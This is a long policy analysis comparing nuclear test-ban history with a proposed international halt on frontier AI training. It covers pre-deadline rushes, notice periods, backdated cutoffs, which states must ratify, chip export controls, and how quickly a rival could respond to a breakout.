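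The official American list gives most yields only as ranges, but it shows what the laboratories did with the time:

| Period | American tests listed above 200 kilotons |
|---|---|
| July 1974 to April 1975 | 0 |
| May to December 1975 | 5 |
| January to 17 March 1976 | 7 |
| After 31 March 1976 | 0 |

Seven of the twelve tests took place in the three months that Kissinger had gained by refusing 1 January as the start date for the limit. The last two were on the same day, two weeks before the limit took effect. The number of tests above 150 kilotons may be higher, because the list does not separate explosions of 150 to 200 kilotons from smaller ones.

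The total number of American tests hardly changed, at 22 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1976, but the laboratories used the time before the limit took effect for the kind of test it would ban. Soviet totals were also steady, at 21, 19 and 21. The largest Soviet underground tests had come earlier in the decade, so the evidence for a rush is clearer for the United States.

It is harder to tell than for 1958 whether the deadline caused the twelve tests or only brought them forward. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, cites press figures of seven American tests above 150 kilotons in the five years from 1969 to 1973. At that rate, twelve tests would have taken more than eight years. Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet Union, adds that both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. The laboratories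 therefore probably carried out some of the twelve tests only because it was their last chance. The limit still ended American tests above 150 kilotons for good.

France's last tests before the CTBT fit the pattern better than China's. Both governments announced during the negotiations that they needed final tests to gather enough data to stop altogether, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, as many as in all of 1991, its last year of testing before its moratorium. The approaching treaty probably determined when France tested, and perhaps whether it did. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, so the deadline does not seem to have sped up its testing. Neither series stopped the treaty, but both governments had limited aims and stopped testing when they had met them.

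### Stockpiling before export controls

There has been no limit on AI training for developers to race against, but the United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Chinese buyers had months of warning for some of these controls and used the time to buy before they took effect.

The Dutch government published licensing rules for some of ASML's chipmaking machines in June 2023. The rules applied from September, but licences let ASML continue some shipments until the end of the year. According to ASML's quarterly results, China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with $1 billion due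 that year and the rest in 2024. In early 2025, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in a single quarter. The US government began requiring licences for that chip in April.

The purchases had other causes besides fear of the controls. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders, many of them for less advanced machines that the rules did not cover. China still accounted for 49 per cent of its sales in early 2024, after the deadline, which supports that explanation. Demand for H20 chips in 2025 was also partly due to the success of DeepSeek's models, which many Chinese companies wanted to run. The deadlines probably brought purchases forward, but the figures do not show by how much.

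The American government learned to give less warning. In October 2023 it announced tighter chip controls due to take effect in 30 days, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. As a result, Chinese companies could not receive many of the chips they had ordered for 2024.

Stockpiled chips were useful long after the controls began. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China after October 2023, and released the model in December 2024. A limit on training would cover such a stockpile better than a limit on sales does, because it restricts what owners may do with chips they already have. But it would work only where inspectors could find the chips.

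Developers do not seem to have timed releases to beat a legal deadline. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market had two more years to comply. OpenAI could have gained those two years by releasing GPT-5 a week earlier, but it released the model on 7 August. This is only weak evidence that developers would not race to train models before a training limit took effect. The new duties mostly required documentation and safety assessments, and they did not threaten any developer's right to train its next model.

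### What a rushed training run leaves behind

A finished training run produces a set of files containing the model's parameters, also called its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer can copy the files at almost no cost and use them indefinitely on any suitable computers. It can also improve the model with post-training or use the model's output to train smaller models.

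The results of a nuclear test also last, but a state that wants to benefit from them has to build warheads, missiles and bombers, which takes years and is hard to hide. An AI developer can run a new model on chips it already owns. If the model is good at AI research, it may help find algorithms that make training runs under the cap more powerful. The last model trained before a limit could therefore matter much more than the last nuclear test did.

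### A worked example of a 12-month notice period

Suppose governments announce that in 12 months they will ban any training run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest run so far, and that the compute used in the largest runs doubles every six months. If the notice period is *n* months and the doubling time is *d* months, the largest run grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*). Here that factor is 2² = 4, so developers can legally train models with 4×10²⁶ FLOP before the ban takes effect.

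| Notice period | Growth if compute doubles every 6 months | Growth if compute doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 21 months, as in the 1974 treaty | 11 times | 5 times |

The notice period only allows this growth, which would have happened without any limit. A rush adds to it. A developer that normally gives a quarter of its chips to its largest run might give it half, which would double the run again, to eight times the original size. Without the rush, the developer would have reached that size six months later, after the limit began.

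Algorithms also improve during the notice period. If they become three times as efficient over that year, a training run four times larger performs like one 12 times larger would have when the limit was announced.

If the limit exempts runs that began before its start date, a developer can begin an enormous run on the last day and let it continue for a year. Negotiators would do better to count every operation from the start date onwards, regardless of when the run began.

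### Freezing training while talks continue

The simplest remedy is to stop large training runs on the day talks open, which removes the notice period. Developers would lose less than the weapons laboratories did when a halt interrupted their work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they could pause a run, use the chips to serve customers, and resume the run later. The main drawbacks would be delayed products, idle chips if customers did not need them all, and the risk of prolonged talks.

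A freeze would also weaken some parties' bargaining positions in the negotiations. The leading developer would have little reason to hurry, because it would already have what it wanted from an agreement, a halt while it was ahead. Developers just behind it would object most, along with any company that had recently paid for a large new data centre.

Military officials resisted this remedy in the nuclear case. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980), the American service chiefs wanted to keep testing during the test-ban talks planned in 1977 and to start the ban late enough to finish key weapons. The State Department's paper from that year indicates how long a delay they might have wanted. It estimates that a year of priority tests would complete some of the planned improvements to short-range weapons, while some improvements to long-range weapons would need two years. Failed tests,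 it warns, could make some programmes take longer. AI developers could make the same argument for delay at any time, because they will always have an unfinished model.

A freeze that everyone expects moves the rush earlier instead of preventing it. In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to freeze testing for one year from the start of talks, and 36 tests took place in the ten weeks before the freeze began. One government can act without warning, as the American government did with chip controls in 2023, but two rival governments would find it harder to prepare a joint freeze in secret.

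### A backdated cutoff

Governments could announce at the start of talks that any eventual limit will apply from the day of the announcement. If they reached agreement a year later, nobody could use a model trained in the meantime in a run that exceeded the limit. Governments often do this with taxes, announcing a change on budget day and later passing a law that applies from that date, so that nobody can profit from the delay.

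This would have done little for nuclear testing, because scientists cannot unlearn a test's results. It suits AI better, because a developer earns money from a model mainly by selling access to it, and customers would notice a forbidden model on sale. It would not stop a company or an army from secretly using such a model.

The parties would also need to know which models existed on the cutoff date. Developers could register a digital fingerprint of each one, which is a short number computed from the model's weights. Altering the weights would change the fingerprint, but nobody could learn anything useful about the model from it. Developers would have to register again after each permitted update, and inspectors would need training records to check that nobody had registered an unfinished model as a finished one.

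The main weakness of an announced date is that developers may not believe it will hold. A developer that doubts it may train anyway and then lobby for an exemption, pointing to its customers and the money it has spent. Lawmakers often grant such exemptions, and the EU's AI Act gave existing models extra time to comply. Investors might also demand compensation for a model that was legal when the developer trained it. The announcement would deter a rush only if both governments publicly committed to the date and neither had a favourite company to protect.

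### A threshold below existing models

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its ban threshold far below the largest existing training runs. A low threshold stops anyone from matching those runs soon, but it does not remove a model that a developer rushed to finish before the ban takes effect, and it can even make rushing more rewarding.

Suppose a developer uses the notice period to train a model with 4×10²⁶ FLOP while its rival stays at 10²⁶, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the limit is 10²⁶, the rival can train an equally capable model within it after about 15 months. If the limit is 10²⁴, the rival needs a 400-fold gain in efficiency, which takes about five and a half years. The lower limit is safer once it applies, but it makes being ahead on the day it starts more valuable, so a backdated cutoff is more necessary when the limit is low.

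The developers furthest behind, probably including Chinese companies and newer American ones, would resist most because a low threshold would lock in the leaders' advantage. The leaders would object to giving up larger models, but they would still have the best models on the market.

Weapons officials argued over the threshold in 1974 as well. An American official later told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted a 600-kiloton limit and that Kissinger had thought this too high. A higher threshold would have reduced the incentive to rush tests before the limit took effect, because more tests would have remained legal, but it would also have achieved less.

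### Limits on improving older models

If developers could not improve a model after the start date, a rushed model would be worth less to them. The draft already limits large post-training runs to 10²³ FLOP. But developers also use post-training to fix faults, such as a newly discovered way to make a model help with a cyberattack. A strict limit would prevent them from fixing those faults, while an exemption for safety work would give them a reason to describe other improvements as safety work.

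Enforcement is harder still. A hundred H100s could complete 10²³ FLOP in about a month, and inspectors would struggle to find a cluster that small. They could enforce the limit at large companies that admit them, but against hardly anyone else who has a copy of the weights. Businesses that adapt models for their own products would oppose the limit, as would the developers that sell to them.

### Registering chips first

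Governments could also begin with a register of AI chips and set the limit once they knew where the chips were. Registration takes nothing away from an honest owner, so it gives developers less reason to rush than a ban does. It would also make any later freeze easier to check. Cloud companies would object to revealing their capacity, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably want exemptions. Anyone planning to cheat would have a reason to hide chips before registration began.

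Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages. This is sensible for verification, but every stage before the ban also gives developers notice that it is coming and time to train larger models first. If registering chips took a year and the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, those runs would grow fourfold before registration was complete. Governments could avoid this by announcing the cutoff date on the day registration opened. Developers would then know that a model from an oversized run after that date might never reach the market, even though the limit itself was still a year away.

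## How many actors must agree

A cap on training or a backdated cutoff works only if the right governments support it, and it is easy to miscount them. Any such limit involves four groups: actors that can do what it forbids, actors that nearly can, states that must consent before the agreement takes effect, and actors whose cooperation inspectors need. These groups overlap but are rarely the same size. The CTBT is still not in force largely because its negotiators required the consent of a long list of states with reactors, most of which were never likely to test.

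### The four groups in nuclear testing

Only the eight states with known tests, and probably Israel, are able to test. It is harder to say which others are close. During the CTBT talks, the International Atomic Energy Agency listed 68 states that had, or had once had, nuclear capabilities such as reactors, but most were a long way from a bomb. The treaty requires consent from 44 states. It also needs states to host its monitoring network. UNIDIR counts 37 that were to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory, and others host the rest of the network.

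In 1996 the negotiators of the test ban treaty cared mainly about eight states: the five established nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Nearly all the other states with reactors had promised not to build nuclear weapons. One of them, North Korea, later left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which shows that even a careful list of the states that matter can go out of date within ten years.

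### How 44 states came to hold a veto

Britain, Russia and China wanted the test ban treaty to bind India, Israel and Pakistan from the day it took effect. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that merely requiring a set number of ratifications could not guarantee that any of the important states would be among those ratifying. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that singled out the five established nuclear powers and these three states. Almost everyone disliked it. Egypt and other Arab states feared that it would legitimise Israel's nuclear status, India and Israel complained of being singled out, and some of the established powers did not want to share their special category.

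A longer list avoided the insult of singling out the eight states of concern by including others that worried nobody. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, first tried a list of the 37 states that would host monitoring stations, reasoning that agreeing to host a station implied some commitment to the treaty. India rejected that implication and withdrew its stations from the network.

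Ramaker then settled on the conference members with reactors, which produced the list of 44 countries. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), shows that even Peru, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had to ratify. The negotiators evidently understood that a place on the list was a veto, because they worded the formula to exclude Iraq so that Saddam Hussein could not obstruct the treaty.

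India had already said it would not join. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries that insisted on including India did not want the treaty to enter into force. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) later called the clause a product of "backroom manoeuvres" against the states close to having nuclear weapons.

The other negotiators accepted the clause partly because they had neglected it, since the entry-into-force rule in earlier treaties had been settled easily at the end. By June 1996 they had little time left and feared that reopening the text would destroy the agreement. President Clinton pressed the British prime minister at a summit that month, and Weston received instructions to be more flexible, but the instructions came too late. British officials also expected a strict rule to reassure Pakistan enough to sign, which would isolate India, but Pakistan voted for the treaty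 and refused to sign it.

Russia may have been bluffing. A former American official told Rebecca Johnson, who was writing for UNIDIR, that Russia had sent a message suggesting the five established powers could conclude the treaty among themselves if the talks failed. If it was bluffing, Ramaker conceded the veto to a government that would have settled for less.

Requiring every state to ratify is risky even when each is likely to do so. If each has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all ratify is 96 per cent for two states, 85 per cent for eight and 41 per cent for 44. In practice, states' decisions are linked. Pakistan's depends on India's, for example, so one refusal can lead to another.

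### What a lower bar would have changed

The negotiators considered several easier conditions:

| Condition | Who proposed it | Satisfied in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 65 ratifications by any states | Japan (30), Australia and Indonesia (60), India (65) | Yes |
| 40 ratifications, including the five established powers | Sweden | No: China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| 75 ratifications after five years, unless the ratifying states decided otherwise | Ramaker | Probably |
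| The five established powers, India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain | No |
| All 44 listed states | Adopted | No: nine are missing |

The table slightly overstates the advantage of simple counts. Britain, France and Russia ratified knowing that the treaty would not bind them until the United States and China were bound too, and under an easier rule they might have waited. If the treaty had entered into force without the United States and China, inspectors also could not have visited the test sites in Nevada or at Lop Nor.

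An easier rule would have added pressure on the states outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. As that number approached, the Clinton administration warned the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence if the convention started without it, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. When the Senate voted on the CTBT two years later, that treaty could not take effect without the United States, so rejecting it blocked it for everyone.

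### Counting the actors in AI

Few developers can train frontier models, and most of them are American. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as the five with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI has studied American companies more closely than Chinese ones, but it is unlikely to have missed a large Chinese developer because China has a small share of the world's chips.

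China's share of AI computing power depends on what one counts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. That is about 4 per cent of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so smuggling could account for most of the difference.

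Chinese developers are nevertheless close to the frontier. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 ByteDance's best model scored 39 points below Anthropic's on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. If the scores work like chess ratings, users would have preferred Anthropic's model about 56 per cent of the time.

Inspectors would need help from companies that might not train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The few firms that make the chips, the memory and the machines could tell inspectors where new supplies are going.

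| Group | Nuclear testing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Eight states, probably nine | About five American developers |
| Close | A few of the 68 states with reactors | Leading Chinese developers, a few others |
| Must consent | 44 states | Not settled; at least the United States and China |
| Must cooperate | Hosts of monitoring stations | Cloud companies, chip makers and their governments |

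### What enlarges the group

These numbers apply to the frontier, and a limit set below it would catch many more developers. By mid-2025 the count of known models looked like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models above it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2 with published estimates |
| 10²⁵ | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 |
| 10²³ | At least 324 |

The 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral of France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The two largest models were xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Two governments could therefore have covered every developer known to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not every developer above 10²⁵. At the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the group is larger still.

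The number of actors who must agree also grows if the compute threshold stays fixed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Better algorithms add to this growth. If efficiency tripled each year, the twelve developers could, after about two years, match what only two had done.

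When a developer openly releases a model's weights, actors that could never have paid for the original training can download the model and build on it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. A halt to large training runs would eventually leave developers with no better models to release, but they could still release those they had already trained. An agreement would have to ban that separately, and Beijing has made open models a centrepiece of its AI strategy.

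### The case for starting with two governments

Scher and colleagues propose starting with an agreement between the United States and China because most frontier development happens there and because a small number of decision-makers can change the rules quickly. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later.

Their estimates of how long other developers would take to catch up are the best argument for including China, but also show the limits of an agreement between only two countries. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. Including China therefore gives about four times as much time, though it is unclear how far beyond the present frontier the danger begins.

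A deal between the United States and China would also answer the objection that American officials raise most often. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that Beijing has selfish reasons to talk, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American company in a hurry. This argument relies on a guess about Beijing's thinking, but it does not depend on trust or goodwill.

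The obvious precedent, the partial test ban of 1963, needed only three ratifications, from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three could tolerate this because their arsenals were so much larger. A small AI coalition could not tolerate outsiders in the same way if one of them might train a more powerful system than any member had.

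### Countries and companies outside the deal

If the United States has 72 per cent of AI computing power and China has 10, other countries have about 18. Based on Stanford's total, that is roughly three million H100 equivalents, and 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. None of these countries has close to three million on its own, and American companies own many of the chips in them. Even so, their combined share is large enough that the United States and China could not ignore them for long.

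Third countries would also have a grievance, because a cap on training would leave latecomers behind the leaders. India objected to the CTBT on similar grounds, because it froze nuclear arsenals at unequal levels. Scher and colleagues propose offering these countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that refuse. Access to chips is a substantial offer to a country that cannot make them, and more than the CTBT offered India, which wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament.

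A company could also move its work to a country outside the agreement by renting computing power there, without moving its offices. Epoch AI notes that American export controls already generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad. But a developer that moved its work would need tens of thousands of chips, and the main companies that rent them out are American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The US government could forbid these companies to host a training run above the agreed limit anywhere in the world.

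The broader response to both problems is to control the supply of AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let members sell AI chips to one another but would normally bar sales to anyone else. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A country that stayed out of the treaty to remain free to train AI would therefore struggle to get the chips it needed.

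*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that this would work. It argues that capability "migrated rather than disappeared" under export controls on China, since the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was soon producing advanced chips for Huawei's phones. The example is accurate but reveals little about how many chips China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. If China has had this much trouble replacing foreign chips, most other countries would have more trouble.

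Smuggling is the better evidence for the sceptics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Supply controls can keep a country well behind, but they would not reliably keep it below a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a thousand chips are enough to reach it. They also do not affect chips that outsiders already own.

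Inspectors would need access to Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state and would object to its signing an agreement as one. A separate arrangement with the manufacturer might be easier than making Taiwan a member.

### A leader with no reason to join

Chip controls cannot help if the holdout is the country that has the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, the lead in computing power will grow, and Washington may see less reason each year to bargain it away. Beijing could suspect that a halt was meant to make the gap permanent. Before the September talks, Chinese state television insisted that any discussion must separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition".

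*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that no government would race if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including itself. It accepts that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might take the gamble. It proposes that other powers threaten force against such a leader, and the treaty draft allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. Such threats might deter a small state, but they are hardly credible against the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

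The objection therefore holds as long as either government believes it can win safely. The test ban is a weak precedent on this point, because the United States expected to stay ahead under it. An AI agreement would require the leading government to believe that being ahead was not safe.

### An entry rule for an AI agreement

The treaty draft on the book's website has the same training thresholds as the one by Scher and colleagues, but none of its fifteen articles sets the number of states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Once it does, members would have 120 days to register their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

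Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty with no entry-into-force rule takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, so leaving the rule out would not avoid the CTBT's problem. In a treaty negotiated by two states, each would have a veto, which they would have in practice anyway. A treaty negotiated by sixty would be harder to bring into force than the CTBT.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from signature to entry into force |
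|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 3 named states | About two months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and any 40 others | Under two years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | Just over four years |
| CTBT | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Draft AI treaty | Not stated | Not applicable |

A reasonable rule for AI would name only the United States and China as countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. A rule that only counted ratifications could bring the treaty into force without either of them, which would achieve little. Inspectors need the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, but naming those countries too would repeat Ramaker's mistake with the monitoring hosts. The Netherlands, for example, should not be able to block the whole agreement by delaying ratification, since it can restrict its machine exports under its own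 law whether or not it has ratified.

The rules for amending a treaty can also create vetoes. Under the website's draft, a majority of a 15-member council can change the compute thresholds, but every member must accept a change to the treaty's main text. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats. Britain, France and Russia would therefore have a place because of their position in 1945, while the chip-making countries would have to seek election. China and the United States could also be outvoted on inspections of their own sites. The two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues would suit them better, though other governments may hesitate to join an agreement they cannot influence.

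### Whether companies make agreement easier

Companies do not add to the number of parties that must agree, since states sign treaties and the leading developers are few enough for a government to supervise. The five largest are all subject to American law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company disabled them for everyone. The order applied to finished models rather than a training run, but it showed that the US government can act quickly against a leading developer. A government order also spares the companies the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves.

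The same companies can make a government less willing to act. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models but held back after American technology companies objected. If these companies resist limits on their competitors' models, perhaps because they use those models themselves, they will presumably resist even more strongly a limit on their own training. Weapons laboratories also lobbied against test bans, but they worked for the state and had no shareholders expecting a return from testing.

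Private ownership also affects how the other side judges a promise. Chinese state television, naming Anthropic, demanded that Washington first prove its rules work on American companies. A Chinese negotiator has to ask whether an American president can hold five rich companies to a limit, and whether the next president will do so. An American negotiator may assume that Beijing can control its developers but doubt that it wants to.

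Companies probably make a limit harder to agree on but easier to carry out. Much of the enforcement could go through cloud companies, which would still earn money from permitted work and so have less to lose than the developers. But Google and Meta also train frontier models on their own chips, so inspectors could not rely on them to report a violation.

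## How long a halt can last

Even if the right governments agree to a limit, each will worry that another might break out of it to gain a lead. A breakout is worthwhile only if the others cannot respond in time. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which it produces a decisive lead. If a secret training programme needs 12 months to produce that lead, monitors take five months to find it and the rival needs three more to restart its own work, the rival has four months to spare. If the programme needs only seven months, the rival is too late, and each government has a reason to resume first.

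### How quickly states could test again

The United States would be fairly slow to resume nuclear testing. In 1993 Clinton ordered the weapons laboratories to stay able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this is still the goal. Complying with safety and environmental rules would take more of that time than the technical work, but a president could waive the rules by declaring a national emergency. A simple test would take six to ten months, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

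Russia could probably test sooner. It has kept its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya ready since its last test in 1990, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Howard Altman (2025) collected estimates from five specialists in *Experts Explain How Long It Would Take Russia To Resume Nuclear Weapons*. Ankit Panda thought Russia could carry out a test with little instrumentation within weeks if its leaders wanted a quick demonstration. Hans Kristensen said the fastest way would be to drive a warhead into an existing tunnel and seal the tunnel, but that this would produce no new data and might leak. He estimated that a fully instrumented test would take several months, possibly more than six. Jon Wolfsthal said the Arctic climate largely confines testing to summer and late autumn.

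China also has a programme for resuming tests, but there seems to be no public estimate of how long resuming would take. The US Defense Department has suggested that China may be preparing to operate its Lop Nur site year-round.

| State | Simple test | Full underground test | Past tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6–10 months | 24–36 months | 1,030 |
| Russia | Weeks to under a year | Several months or more | 715 |
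| China | No public estimate | No public estimate | 45 |

The counts of past tests come from the Hoover Institution, which also summarises the National Research Council's views on what each state could learn from further testing. The council thought that explosions just past the critical point would add little to what American laboratories learn from simulation, but could help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its warheads. It was unsure what use China could make of such small tests, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats this uncertainty as a reason to doubt that China is conducting them. CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* concludes that China would gain most from a general return to testing, which would include larger explosions, because it has the fewest past results to work from.

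With tests of 1 to 100 tons, all three states could partly check their design software and develop low-yield weapons. To deploy a new type of strategic weapon beyond the designs they have already tested, they would probably need several explosions of many kilotons, which the monitoring network could identify unless the tester managed to muffle them. Manufacturing the warheads and fitting them to missiles would then take years. Even the United States could carry out a simple test of its own long before the new weapons were deployed.

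If a country broke the testing halt, others would therefore have a long time to respond. In the early 1960s, according to War on the Rocks, the Kennedy administration similarly concluded that a test ban would benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union found a way to cheat, because the ban could still freeze Soviet progress in the most important classes of weapon.

A long window for responding to a rival's first test does more to preserve the military balance than to preserve the halt. States don't need to respond quickly with tests of their own, but their leaders may want to, and Russia could do so within weeks.

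### The strain since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, hours before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons immediately, "on an equal basis" with other countries. Nuclear tests are the responsibility of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, not the Department of War. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. Putin had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so Trump may have been thinking of delivery systems rather than warheads.

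American officials have since given different accounts of what Trump meant. Three days after the post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests would not be nuclear explosions. An American official in Vienna later repeated the phrase "on an equal basis" without ruling out explosions. In February 2026 DiNanno said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield, and Yeaw put the alleged Chinese test of 2020 at ten tons or more. The Hoover Institution points out that "equal" could therefore mean tests of up to about two kilograms of TNT, if the standard is very small experiments, or of ten tons and above, if it is the 2020 event, which is at least 5,000 times as much.

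Kimball reports that an internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 commits the agency to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. That deadline fits the usual 36-month readiness schedule, which runs to October 2028 if counted from Trump's post, and falls just before his term ends. But the wording does not specify an explosion, and both the NNSA and the military command responsible for nuclear weapons still say there is no technical need for one.

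Russia responded within a week. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov advised immediately preparing for full-scale tests, and Putin ordered officials to draft proposals. Putin's spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium but would test if the United States did. One analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the announcement was a "half step" towards a test. China reaffirmed its moratorium, denied having a secret testing programme and urged the United States to keep its own moratorium. The Deep Cuts Commission thinks China is very unlikely to test first, even though it has more to gain from testing than Russia or the United States.

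None of the three is known to have exploded a nuclear device since Trump's post. *The CTBT at 30*, published by the Arms Control Association in October 2026, found no state openly violating the treaty and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

The political commitment behind the halt is nevertheless weaker than it was. In April 2025 Ifri found little public evidence that any of the three was seriously considering explosive tests, and noted that most of the threats were conditional or came from former officials. Within seven months, two sitting presidents had issued orders about testing. At the United Nations in August 2026, the disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even contemplating a resumption was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article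 in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, described the voluntary moratorium as in doubt because of the American administration's approach.

The more serious change is that Russia and the United States now openly make their restraint conditional on what others do. For most of its history, the halt worked like a set of separate national decisions. Washington maintains that Russia and China have already tested, so by its own account the American condition for resuming has been met. The long time needed to prepare a test may now do more to preserve the halt than the pledge does, because it gives Congress and other governments a chance to object before a test takes place.

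### A model of the response window for AI

Nobody has broken out of a halt on AI training, so estimates of the response window must come from theory. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries. Gan assumes that the leader has just built a system that can automate the engineering side of AI research and that the follower is six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

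The follower advances in two ways: through its own research and through diffusion, which is its learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

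*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. Suppose the gap is 100 units, *δ* is 13.2 per cent and *a* is 3.4 units. The follower at first gains 16.6 units a month, which would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is 50 units it gains only 10 a month, and in the end it takes about 12 months to catch up.

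Next, suppose both countries pause. Neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep buying chips. Gan assumes that a country's stock of chips doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles its speed. If the follower starts a secret programme two years into the pause, it has 16 times as many chips as at the start and does its own research four times as fast. It can then reach the leader's frozen model in less than half the time it would have needed at the start of the pause.

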